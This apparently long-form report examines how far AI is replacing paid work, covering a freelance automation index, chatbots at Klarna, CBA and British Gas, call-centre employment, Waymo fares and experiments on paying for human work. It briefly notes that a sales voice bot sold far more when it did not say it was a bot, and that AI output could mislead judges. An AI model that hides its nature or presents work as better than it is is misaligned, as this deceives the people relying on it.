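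The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 on projects that typically take a professional more than a day. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, more than six times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

This kind of work is difficult to judge. For a bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have been misled. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. The index therefore relies on human judges, which makes its results more credible than automatic scores would be.

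The projects also favour AI because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and work that required dealing with people, so the jobs in the index involve little human contact. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks like these are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. A freelancer who animates an advertisement gets a brief and a recording of the voiceover, but an employee in a marketing department may first have to work out that the company needs an advertisement, then persuade colleagues to agree on what it should say.

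Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a single, unusual employer, so this doesn't show how the models would do in an ordinary accounts department. But it suggests that an agent able to complete a given share of freelance projects is still some way from replacing the same share of remote employees.

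Price may also slow replacement a little. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full amount every time, with 15.8% of the results good enough to accept, each accepted project would have cost about $949 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with a median of $200 and an average of $633 for a human. This estimate is high because many projects won't have used the whole budget, although it leaves out the time clients spend finding the failures. The cost of each accepted project also falls as agents succeed more often.

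The index's judges consider only whether the files are good enough, not whether clients care who does the work. Many clients probably wouldn't care. Someone who orders a floor plan from a stranger online has already given up meeting the person who draws it, and mostly wants the measurements to be right. The freelancer's best protection is that the machine's work still isn't good enough more than half the time, but this protection has been shrinking quickly. Remote employees have more protection for now, because much of their work is dealing with colleagues and clients. But much of that work exists only because their colleagues are people, and it would shrink if software took over those colleagues' jobs.

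## Customer service and driverless taxis

People who phone a bank or an energy company now often reach software first, and passengers in several American cities can order a car with no driver. In both markets a machine replaces a person, so customers' reactions are direct evidence of whether people refuse machines, unlike the return to classrooms and clinics. Most people say they try to get past a company's chatbot to a human, but riders in San Francisco have paid more for a driverless taxi.

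### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. Its chatbot handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, early in 2024, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna said the bot did the work of 700 full-time agents. Finextra's *Klarna rethinks AI customer service push* reports that Klarna's whole workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to reduce it to 2,000.

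In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always speak to a person. He also said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the recruits would log in from home, much as Uber drivers do, and eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna was using through outsourcing firms. Klarna was mostly planning to replace people with other people, and the bot continued to handle two thirds of enquiries, although many outlets reported a retreat from AI.

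OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that Siemiatkowski soon said the headlines were wrong and AI was getting more of the work. In a podcast interview, also covered by Customer Experience Dive, he said AI would answer the easy questions, human help would become a "VIP experience", and Klarna's headcount would keep falling in the long term. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the company said the bot did the work of more than 850 agents. That is about a fifth more than at the launch. Klarna calculates these figures itself and has an interest in impressing investors, but there is no sign that it gave the bot less to do.

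Commonwealth Bank of Australia did reverse its decision, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI "voice bot" was answering calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that in August the bank conceded that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and let the staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy.

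The bank had expected the bot to remove 2,000 calls a week, according to The Market Online. That is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 workers. Many call-centre agents answer several times as many, so the cuts may have been too deep even if the bot had worked as planned. The bank seems to have misjudged its workload, which would have been a mistake whether or not customers minded talking to software. It kept using automation for simple queries afterwards, People Matters reports.

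### British Gas

Centrica, which owns the energy supplier British Gas, announced 500 job cuts in June 2026 and another 800 in July. According to STV News' *British Gas owner Centrica plans overhaul with 1,300 job cuts*, only about 500 are customer-contact jobs in the company's own team, and the plans also cover outsourced support work abroad and central office functions. Some headlines described all 1,300 as contact-centre jobs. Centrica expects its customer operations workforce to shrink by about 14%. The cuts will take two years.

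The company and the GMB union disagree about the cause of the job cuts. CXM's *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs* quotes Centrica's chief executive, Chris O'Shea, as saying that AI "isn't driving these particular job reductions" and that customers have changed their behaviour. The union says the company is giving the jobs to chatbots. Both could be partly right. Calls have fallen by 20%, and more than nine in ten customers try a digital channel first, but "digital" includes the website and the app as well as the chatbot. Centrica (2026) told investors that most customers now serve themselves, mainly through the app.

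A customer who looks up a bill on her phone doesn't need an agent, human or artificial. The app shifts some of the work to her, as self-checkout does, but unlike self-checkout it often takes her less time than dealing with an employee did. People debating whether customers will talk to machines can easily miss this kind of displacement, because the customer no longer has to talk to anyone.

Customers don't seem to have become less satisfied. Centrica reports fewer complaints per customer, and British Gas's average rating on the review site Trustpilot rose from 4.3 stars to 4.4. That average could hide worse service for a minority, such as older customers who don't use apps or people in complicated disputes about debt. Centrica also published these figures before making most of the cuts.

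### Call-centre employment

Three companies are a small sample, and journalists notice reversals more readily than software that keeps working. Total employment is a fairer measure, and it is falling slowly. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio's quarterly figures go back to 2009 and show year-over-year declines in all of the last eight quarters and none before. The decline began in rich countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

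Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts that forecast with the outsourcing industry's growth in the Philippines. Philippine contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

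Growth in the Philippines is compatible with a worldwide decline if work is moving there from more expensive countries. AI may even be speeding up the move. In Fortune, the economist Emma Harrington suggests that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software reduces language barriers. The Philippine total also includes back-office work, and it stops at the end of 2025, while the steepest fall in Revelio's data came in the most recent quarter of 2026. The Philippine figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not already wiped out call centres, but they are of little use for predicting what happens next.

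It is also hard to say how much of the worldwide fall AI has caused. The Straits Times cites research in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. A firm with a fixed number of issues would then need only 87% as many workers (1/1.15), so giving human agents better software could cut employment by 13% even if no customer talked to a bot. The actual fall is less than half of that, and some of it may be due to ordinary cost-cutting or the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping.

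The potential savings are much larger than that. *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human and a few pence or cents with an AI agent, and argues that the main obstacle to using AI has been that the technology isn't good enough yet. Salesforce, an American software company, has gone further than the average firm and says AI has cut its customer service costs by $100 million. In the BBC's *Will AI mean the end of call centres?*, a Salesforce executive disputes reports that this meant 4,000 job losses and says a large percentage of those people moved to other work around customer service.

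Workers who move to other jobs aren't necessarily as well off. Revelio followed people who left call centres in middle-income countries. Half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, and only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software.

### Why people ask for a human

The decline might be slower still if customers could choose. YouGov's *A deep dive into British customer service preferences* reports that in April 2025 only 1% of Britons said a chatbot was their favourite way to contact a company, although 18% used one. Lagonsin's *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (2026) cites a survey for Twilio, a communications software company, in which 83% of Australians said they try to avoid AI agents and reach a person. Tangermann's *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk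 to an AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 Americans in which more than half said they had tried to get round a bot. Of those, 44% shouted "human" or "person" down the phone and 17% swore at the bot.

The other surveys suggest that people may want human agents simply because the bots often don't work. Only 25% of the Australians said that AI agents fully resolve their query most or all of the time, and about half said this happens rarely or never. A desire for human company when something goes wrong is a weaker explanation, because YouGov's respondents chose email (33%) slightly more often than the telephone (31%), and an email exchange offers very little company.

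Even a customer with no feelings about bots would avoid one that failed this often. According to the Twilio survey, an AI interaction saves the customer 63 seconds. Suppose a failed attempt wastes three minutes, the longest that most of the Americans said they would give an automated system. If the bot succeeds with probability *q*, trying it saves an average of 63*q* − 180(1 − *q*) seconds, so it saves time only when *q* is above 180/243, or about 74%.

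| Chance that the bot solves the problem | Average effect of trying it first |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | Lose about 2 minutes |
| 50% | Lose about 1 minute |
| 74% | Break even |
| 90% | Save about 40 seconds |

The exact threshold depends on the three-minute figure, and a customer who has to explain everything again to a human will lose more time than that. Still, the calculation fits an otherwise puzzling result in the American survey, which is that the same people who shout at bots were mostly willing to use a good one. In that survey, 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Similarly, a third of the Australians said they would prefer AI to a human if it were faster.

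Parloa, which paid for the American survey, sells AI agents for customer service, so it benefits from a finding that people hate the present bots and would welcome better ones. Twilio has a similar interest. This doesn't make the answers false, but the vendors chose the questions, and the 85% were imagining a product that most of them had probably never used. There is some early evidence from real customers of the British supplier Octopus Energy. Its head, Greg Jackson, said that replies written by AI scored 80% for satisfaction, against 65% for those by trained staff, according to TheWrap's *AI Satisfies Customers Better than Human Customer Support, CEO Says*. Jackson was also promoting his company's technology, and the customers may not have known whether a person or an AI had written to them.

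Some of the dislike is probably of the machine itself. In the Twilio survey, 57% of Australians said being sent to a bot instead of a human made them feel frustrated or undervalued, compared with 37% of people across all 18 countries and markets surveyed. Customers might still feel undervalued if the software improved, because a company that could afford to put a person on the line has chosen not to. TechRadar's *Rude Britannia* reports that 40% of shoppers say they would pay extra to speak to a human. Few companies have tried charging for it, so nobody knows how many would pay.

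Customers rarely get to choose between a bot and a person at different prices. The firm makes that choice and saves the wages, while the customer spends an extra ten minutes getting help. A customer who picked her energy supplier for its tariff, or her bank because her parents used it, is unlikely to leave over one bad call, so firms can automate further than their customers would like. Conversely, a bank that fears its regulator or its union may keep people on the phones for questions that customers would happily settle in an app. The number of call-centre jobs is therefore a poor measure of how much people value talking to someone.

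### What riders pay for a car with no driver

Taxi passengers do choose for themselves, and they see the prices first. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Obi, a fare-comparison app, has twice compared Waymo's prices with those of Uber and Lyft, whose drivers are human. inbusinessPHX's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo's Entry into the Rideshare Market Released* describes the 2025 comparison, which used nearly 90,000 rides in San Francisco. The second covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

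| Average fare | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | $4.85 | $2.22 |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | $5.99 | $4.22 |

At the start of 2026, a driverless ride still cost more than an Uber, but the premium had fallen by more than half. Waymo's fare barely changed. Most of the narrowing came from higher prices at Uber and Lyft, perhaps partly because the second comparison included Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year's Eve. The premium also varied widely around the average. In 2025 a Waymo at peak times cost almost $9.50 more than an Uber, according to SlashGear's *Here's How Much A Waymo Ride Will Cost You*.

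Many people have paid for driverless rides. The market research firm YipitData estimated that by spring 2025 Waymo was taking about a quarter of ride-hailing spending in the part of San Francisco it served, less than two years after it began charging there. Asplund estimates in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* that Waymo's annualized revenue rose from $284 million at the end of 2025 to $355 million in February 2026. Nationally, Waymo is still far smaller than Uber.

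The premium doesn't show that the typical passenger prefers to travel without a driver. Waymo has few cars, so it can fill them with the people who like them most and charge them more. If a fifth of San Franciscans would pay $5 extra to avoid a driver and everyone else would pay $5 extra to have one, a small fleet could still run full at a premium. As Waymo adds cars, it will have to attract less enthusiastic riders, and its premium should shrink. The fares do rule out a general refusal to ride without a human driver, which would have been reasonable to predict in 2015.

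### Safety, privacy, tips and novelty

Waymo's cars seem to crash less than human drivers. The company's own researchers found that its first 57 million driverless miles had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. But the risk on a single taxi ride is already very small. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one person per 28 million three-mile trips. US transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, so eliminating that risk would be worth about 47 cents per trip. Including injuries would raise the figure, though part of the harm falls on people outside the car. A cool-headed passenger might pay an extra dollar for the safer car, which is less than the premium over Uber and far less than that premium was in 2025.

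Some passengers, especially women, worry about getting into a stranger's car late at night, and in 2025 Uber began letting American women request a woman driver. A driverless car removes that worry. It also lets people make phone calls, choose the music, or sit in silence without seeming rude. For these riders a human driver makes the trip worse, which people who cite demand for human presence as evidence against total automation seldom consider.

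Tips account for some of the gap as well, because a Waymo passenger has nobody to tip. Someone who always adds 20% would have paid $20.96 for the average Uber in the winter comparison, more than the $19.69 for a Waymo, though a Lyft would still have been cheaper at $18.56 with the tip. But a 2019 study of millions of Uber trips found that riders tipped on only about 16% of them. The average passenger therefore saves well under a dollar by not tipping, which can't explain the premium that most people paid.

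The effect of novelty is harder to measure. Visitors to San Francisco ride in a Waymo for the experience, much as they ride a cable car. The premium fell from $4.85 to $2.22 in under a year, which could be due to fading novelty, a growing fleet or holiday prices at Uber. Residents who commute by Waymo every week aren't doing it for the novelty, but they may like the clean, identical cars, which are unrelated to the absence of a driver.

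In Austin and Atlanta, someone who requests an ordinary Uber may get a Waymo, as Sacra's *Waymo leverages Uber Lyft demand* explains. The fare is the same, and passengers can ask for a human driver instead. The share who do so would be better evidence of passengers' tastes than any comparison of prices in San Francisco, because Uber's driverless and human-driven rides differ in fewer other ways.

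Tesla's rides in the Bay Area cost an average of $1.99 per kilometre, less than half of what the others charged, according to Obi (2026). A human safety driver still came along, so the rides aren't evidence about driverless travel. Waits were also long, and Axios suspects that Tesla was subsidising the fares to win customers. But an operator that could make money at such fares with no staff in the car could succeed even if passengers didn't prefer machines, as long as they didn't mind them very much.

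### What happens to the drivers

Unless people are travelling more, driverless cars are taking rides that human drivers would otherwise have had. Good evidence on drivers' earnings is scarce, partly because most Uber and Lyft drivers are self-employed and paid by the trip. When there is less work, they wait longer between passengers, earn less per hour, and eventually do something else, none of which would appear in layoff statistics. The higher Uber fares in the winter comparison don't show that drivers were doing well, because Uber decides how much of each fare to pass on to them.

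Waymo does create some jobs for people who clean, charge and repair its cars, and for remote assistants who advise the software in ambiguous situations. The company said in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, and that some were in the Philippines. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, so even with the cleaners and mechanics included, the new jobs replace only a small share of the driving jobs. Part of the new work has also gone to the country that has so far gained from the reshuffling of call-centre jobs.

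### What the person added

Taxi drivers and call-centre agents both spend the day helping strangers, but customers need different things from them. Most taxi passengers want to reach an address. Once software can drive them there safely, a driver can still offer conversation, help with a suitcase and local knowledge, but some passengers find it awkward to share a small space with a stranger. Passengers who need help getting from the door to the car lose much more without a driver, and for a wheelchair user that help may matter more than the driving.

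People who call a helpline have often tried the app already. They want someone who can understand an unusual problem and has the authority to fix it, and many bots lack both. Callers who insist on a human want that understanding and authority at least as much as warmth. When Twilio asked what makes an exchange with a company feel genuinely human, a third of Australian respondents chose having the company acknowledge their specific situation, and 31% chose compensation or a refund when something goes wrong, though companies could already let their software give refunds.

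## Experiments on what people pay for human work

Waymo and Uber rides differ in more than whether there is a driver, so their fares are only a rough guide to what passengers would pay for that difference alone. Experiments can isolate the value of human work better by keeping the product the same and changing only who made it, or who people think made it. In most of these experiments, people rate human work more highly. The evidence that they also pay more for it is weaker, and for some purchases they prefer the machine.

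### Wanting what others can't have

Imas argues that human-made goods will keep their value partly because they are exclusive. His evidence starts with experiments that did not involve AI. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) gave people $15 for a dull task and let them spend it on a custom T-shirt. Each person wrote down the most she would pay, and the researchers then set a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than the price bought the shirt at that price. This rule gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who values the shirt at $4 may have to buy it for $5 if she writes $6, and may miss the chance to buy it for $3 if she writes $2.

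In some sessions, a die roll in front of the group first barred one to three people from bidding. The others' median offer was $5, compared with $2.50 when everybody could bid.

In a shirt auction with 274 people, barring people at random from getting the shirt raised bids by 78 cents on average, when the mean bid was only $1.41. Barring those who had said they wanted it least had a much weaker effect. Bidders seem to have enjoyed owning something that someone who wanted it more couldn't get.

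The effect was smaller online, where nobody could see who had missed out. A hundred people bid for a print of a painting by one of the researchers, first as if everyone could buy one and then as if a random 40% could not. The median offer rose from $4 to $6. Imas writes in an essay that it nearly doubled, but that was true only of the 53% who offered more when others would miss out, whose median rose from $5 to $9. Another 22% offered less.

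Neither experiment varied who made the shirt or the painting, so these results are about exclusivity, not human work. A later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel varied both. People bid for physical art prints, which the researchers described as involving more or less AI and as either the only copy or one of many. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Exclusivity therefore raised the ratio of the human-made print's price to the AI-made print's price by about 19% (1.44/1.21), which is a useful but modest advantage for a human artist. Imas's explanation is that people think of anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist.

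Imas extends the argument to teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers, but these experiments give little support for that. A hospital patient wants a nurse to come when she rings, and gains nothing if other patients have no nurse. Teaching fits the argument a little better, since some parents presumably value a selective school partly because other children can't get in. But a school can be exclusive without human teachers, as Alpha School's fees show. Imas also thinks people value a nurse's warmth and attention, which is more plausible, but an auction of art prints can't test it.

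### Frames and lenses

In four studies published in 2021, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni looked for the kinds of product where human labour matters most. In one, described by Knowledge at Wharton, people chose between handmade and machine-made glasses that cost the same. They preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform and of higher quality, but overwhelmingly preferred handmade frames because they wanted their glasses to look unusual.

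In the other study, people could have a tattoo applied by an artist or by a robot supervised by an artist, and could have one removed by a doctor or by a robot supervised by a doctor. The researchers told them the results would be identical. People preferred the human for both, but were much more open to a robot removing tattoos than applying them.

The researchers conclude that human labour adds most value to symbolic goods, which people use to express who they are. The glasses cost the same whoever made them, so that study didn't measure how much extra anyone would have paid. Some people may also have doubted that a robot could tattoo as well as an artist, despite the researchers' assurances. And plenty of paid work, such as boiler repair, is more like the lenses than the frames, because few customers want the result to be unusual.

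### Stories and songs

Readers often care who wrote a story, so fiction ought to be a favorable case for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. Half the readers knew that ChatGPT had written it, and the rest were led to think that Brown had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus readers would give up, or how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to see the ending. As in the T-shirt experiment, a random price determined who got it.

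Readers who knew about the AI thought the story was more predictable and less authentic, and rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall. But they offered almost exactly as much money for the ending (the averages differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1%) and almost as much work. They spent only about 2% less time reading.

Abel and Johnson then asked readers whether they would have paid a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing. But among these people, those who thought Brown had written the story offered no more than those who knew ChatGPT had written it.

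This is one of the clearest demonstrations that stated support for human work may disappear when people face even a tiny price. But the stakes were very low, and people halfway through a story want to know how it ends. Many participants might never have picked up a book with "written by ChatGPT" on the cover. They also chose in private, and some people buy human-made things partly so that others will notice.

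*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people heard pop and electronic dance songs, some made by humans and some by AI. On average, listeners liked the AI songs more. When the researchers revealed which songs were AI-generated, people became less keen to hear those songs again and less willing to pay for them. Pop listeners accounted for most of the change. In an earlier experiment that used only electronic dance music, an AI label made no difference to people's ratings.

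Pop fans may follow a singer's life as well as the songs, while people dancing to electronic music may not know who made the track. That would fit the difference between frames and lenses. It would also mean that a taste for human musicians protects stars more than it protects the people who write background music for shops.

### Robot couriers

At Alibaba's parcel stations at Chinese universities, students can collect a parcel themselves or pay for a courier or a robot vehicle to bring it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied 32 stations between January and November 2024. Robots carried 57% of the 241,517 parcels that people paid to have delivered.

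The study did not assign customers at random, so it is a field study rather than an experiment, and waiting times and fees also influenced their choices. The result still rules out any strong general dislike of robots among these customers. But they are an unusual group. Only about 3% of the 7.5 million parcels at the stations were delivered, while the rest were collected by their recipients, and university students are probably more comfortable with robots than older people are.

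What was in the parcel mattered. People were 11.5 percentage points more likely to choose the robot for condoms, sex toys and lingerie. In bad weather they were 1.6 points less likely to choose it. The parcel's value made very little difference, since doubling it raised the robot's chances by less than one point. (The paper puts the effect at 0.97% for every 1% of value, but its own regression implies an effect at least 100 times smaller.)

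### Embarrassment

People who need professional advice, like students who buy condoms, don't want to be judged. *Clients Prefer AI to Human Advisers When Details Are Embarrassing* (Vereckey, 2026) reports on three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. When the researchers described a human and an AI adviser as about equally competent, most people preferred the human and were willing to pay more. The preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something shameful, such as frivolous credit card debt or malware from a pornographic website.

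People made this choice even when they thought the human was more competent, so some were willing to accept worse advice to avoid being judged. This counts against the idea that human contact will protect jobs in the caring professions, because debt counsellors, sexual health nurses and therapists spend much of their time hearing things that clients would rather not tell anyone. A good therapist can make clients feel safe, but clients have to attend a first appointment to find that out.

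In other settings, customers want a person there because a person can react to them. Li and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that customers were less willing to accept a robot in luxury service than in ordinary service, because they liked to feel superior to whoever was serving them and couldn't feel superior to a robot. This resembles the pleasure that Imas and Madarász's bidders took in owning what others wanted. The desire to feel superior isn't especially attractive, but it could keep people employed in expensive hotels.

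### When the caller is a bot

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known field experiment on telling customers that they are talking to a bot, though it predates today's chatbots. More than 6,200 customers of a financial company were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a human or a voice bot. When customers didn't know it was a bot, it sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, sales fell by almost 80%.

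The bot was equally competent whether or not it identified itself, so customers were reacting to learning that it was a bot. They thought a bot that had identified itself knew less and cared less, and they were curt with it. But these were unsolicited sales calls, which most people want an excuse to end, so the drop is probably weaker evidence of how customers would treat a bot they had gone to for help.

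People can react very differently when the conversation is useful to them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Some had an interview with a human recruiter, some with an AI, and some could choose. Of this last group, 78% chose the AI. Human recruiters made all the final decisions, and they offered jobs to applicants interviewed by the AI at a 12% higher rate. The applicants weren't paying for anything, and may have chosen the AI because it was more convenient. Still, most of those given a choice were willing to have a fairly personal conversation, with a lot at stake, with a machine.

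### What people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (the entire task). Travel scored highest at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51. People wanted no AI at all in 16% of all answers and in 32% of those about mental health.

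On a separate five-point scale, people trusted a human worker (3.41) and a human working with AI (3.43) about equally, and both more than an AI agent (3.02). When answering in their own words, they often asked for help with a task instead of a finished result. Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the user stays in charge. This description may overstate how much control people want to keep, since only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked to review the work or have the final say.

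The survey is weaker evidence about paid jobs than it looks. Most people don't employ anyone to answer their emails or find them a recipe, so handing those tasks to AI saves them effort without taking paid work from anyone. Everyone in the sample had used AI, and 62% felt positive about it. The spending figures are also hypothetical. The median respondent would pay $10 for a task as a one-off service, but one answered $200,000, which suggests that people don't think carefully about money they won't actually spend.

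### If the machine is better or cheaper

Many of these experiments present human and machine work as equally good, which leaves out the main reason for automating anything. Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a sample of occupations, first given what AI can do now and then supposing that it did the job better than people and at lower cost. The share of occupations that people supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. People therefore accepted automating about two fifths of the occupations they had first wanted to keep human (28 of 70 percentage points).

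Likewise, So and colleagues found that people preferred the AI adviser once the researchers described it as more competent than the human. People in both studies imagined a better machine, and they may be more forgiving of an imaginary robot than of a real one that has just made a mistake.

Four of Alibaba's stations changed their prices during the study, which provides a test with real money. The table shows how much the robot's share of deliveries changed at these stations, after adjusting for changes at the other stations. One yuan is about 14 US cents.

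| Price change | Change in the robot's share, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Human courier, from 2 yuan to 1 | −27.2 |
| Human courier, from 1 yuan to free | −19.7 |
| Robot, from 2.2 yuan to 2.8 | −1.3 |
| Robot, from 1.5 yuan to 2.5 | −14.7 |

At three of the stations, a price change of one yuan (about 14 cents) shifted between 15 and 27 of every hundred choices. The people who switched valued whatever they had liked about the robot at less than that. Here the human became the cheaper option, but there is no obvious reason to think people would be less willing to leave a human for the same saving. The sums are small because a courier handing over a parcel spends only a few seconds with the customer. A preference for a human nanny could be worth far more.

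Price seems to affect people's stated preferences less than their actual choices. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who expected AI to save them "a great deal" of money wanted only about 0.3 points more automation, on the scale from 0 to 4, than people who expected no savings. Trust in the AI had a much larger effect.

### Work people think it wrong to automate

Friis and Riley also found that people considered about 12% of occupations off-limits to automation, however well a machine could do the work, because they found the idea morally repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports repugnance scores on a scale of 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest (2.17).

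These scores probably combine several feelings. Athletes probably score highly for the same reason human chess is still popular, while people may object to a machine judge because they think a machine has no right to punish anyone. The order of the top few occupations means little, because each received only about 25 ratings.

A person's moral objection to automating a job isn't a measure of what they would pay for a human to do it, and a human nanny can cost a family more than its rent. Therapy is among the jobs people object to automating, but many people already take their troubles to a chatbot. Some of them may sincerely think AI therapy is wrong, while others don't object to it, and a company offering it needs only enough customers to stay in business.

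But moral objections can protect jobs in a way that tastes can't, because voters can ban a service that other people would buy. Illinois has already banned AI therapy. How many jobs such bans could protect depends on the size of the occupations. Childcare workers far outnumber administrative judges, for example, so 12% of occupations need not be 12% of jobs.

For about another 30% of occupations, people didn't support automation even if a machine could do the work better and more cheaply, but they didn't find it repugnant either. Perhaps they doubted that the machine would be better, or were thinking of the people who would lose their jobs. Opinion seems most likely to change about these occupations.

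### When people can't tell the difference

If people can't tell human work from a machine's, their preference for human work is a preference for a label. People already can't tell the difference in much writing, music and art. Listeners in Friedrichsen and colleagues' study liked the AI songs more until they knew AI had made them. Readers accepted a GPT-4 story as the work of a real, respected author. Columbia Business School describes an experiment with 28 pictures, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. People generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could.

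That doesn't make the preference irrational or worthless. Imas and Madarász note that people pay far more for real diamonds than for fakes that look the same. Diamond sellers can prove what they are selling, but a novelist will find it harder to prove that she didn't use ChatGPT, and a seller of AI novels has an incentive to hide it. The sales bot that wasn't disclosed as a bot sold about five times as much as the one that was.

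Labelling rules could help, but someone has to decide how much AI use to allow. Friedrichsen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't require a label on every use, so a musician who lets AI write the lyrics may not need to mention it if a human keeps final control. Buyers may be stricter than the law. In the 2023 paper *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art less when they knew AI had been involved, even if it had only assisted a human artist. A strict "made by humans" label might therefore earn the highest premium but exclude most working artists as AI tools become normal.

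It may also matter whether labels make people value human work more or AI work less. In a 2023 study by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague, people who knew the source thought better of human work but no worse of AI work, according to MIT Sloan. Friedrichsen and colleagues, however, found that people valued AI songs less when told that AI had made them. If labels work mainly by raising the value of human work, human artists can advertise their work as human-made without waiting for a law that requires AI companies to disclose theirs.

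This applies to phone calls, text chats and video, and to a large part of what therapists, tutors and advisers now do, but not to hairdressers or nurses, at least until robots look much more like people.

### Experience and age

Some evidence suggests that dislike of machines fades as people use them. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after the researchers allowed for trust and other differences. But how often people used AI in general made no clear difference. And people who like the idea of automation are presumably the first to try it, so their attitude may have led them to use AI.

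The parcel data have the same problem. Compared with new customers, people whose last delivery came by robot were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose a robot again, and people whose last delivery came from a human were about 50 points less likely to choose one. Li and colleagues attribute this to habit. Some of it must be habit, but people who had always preferred human couriers would produce the same pattern. If robots steadily won people over, each extra robot delivery should make customers noticeably more likely to choose a robot, but it added at most 0.2 points, or two points over ten deliveries.

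Abel and Johnson found that the effect of the AI label didn't differ significantly between younger and older readers, or between people who knew more and less about AI. This was one experiment with one story, and its sample of 654 is too small to detect modest differences between groups. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the preference for human work will die out with the older generation. Puntoni expects the preference to last, and perhaps to grow stronger as machines do more, because a handmade thing stands out more when few things are handmade. That could well be true of glasses frames, but it is harder to see why it would be true of parcels, where young customers offered both options already choose the robot slightly more than half the time.

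## What the cases have in common and where they differ

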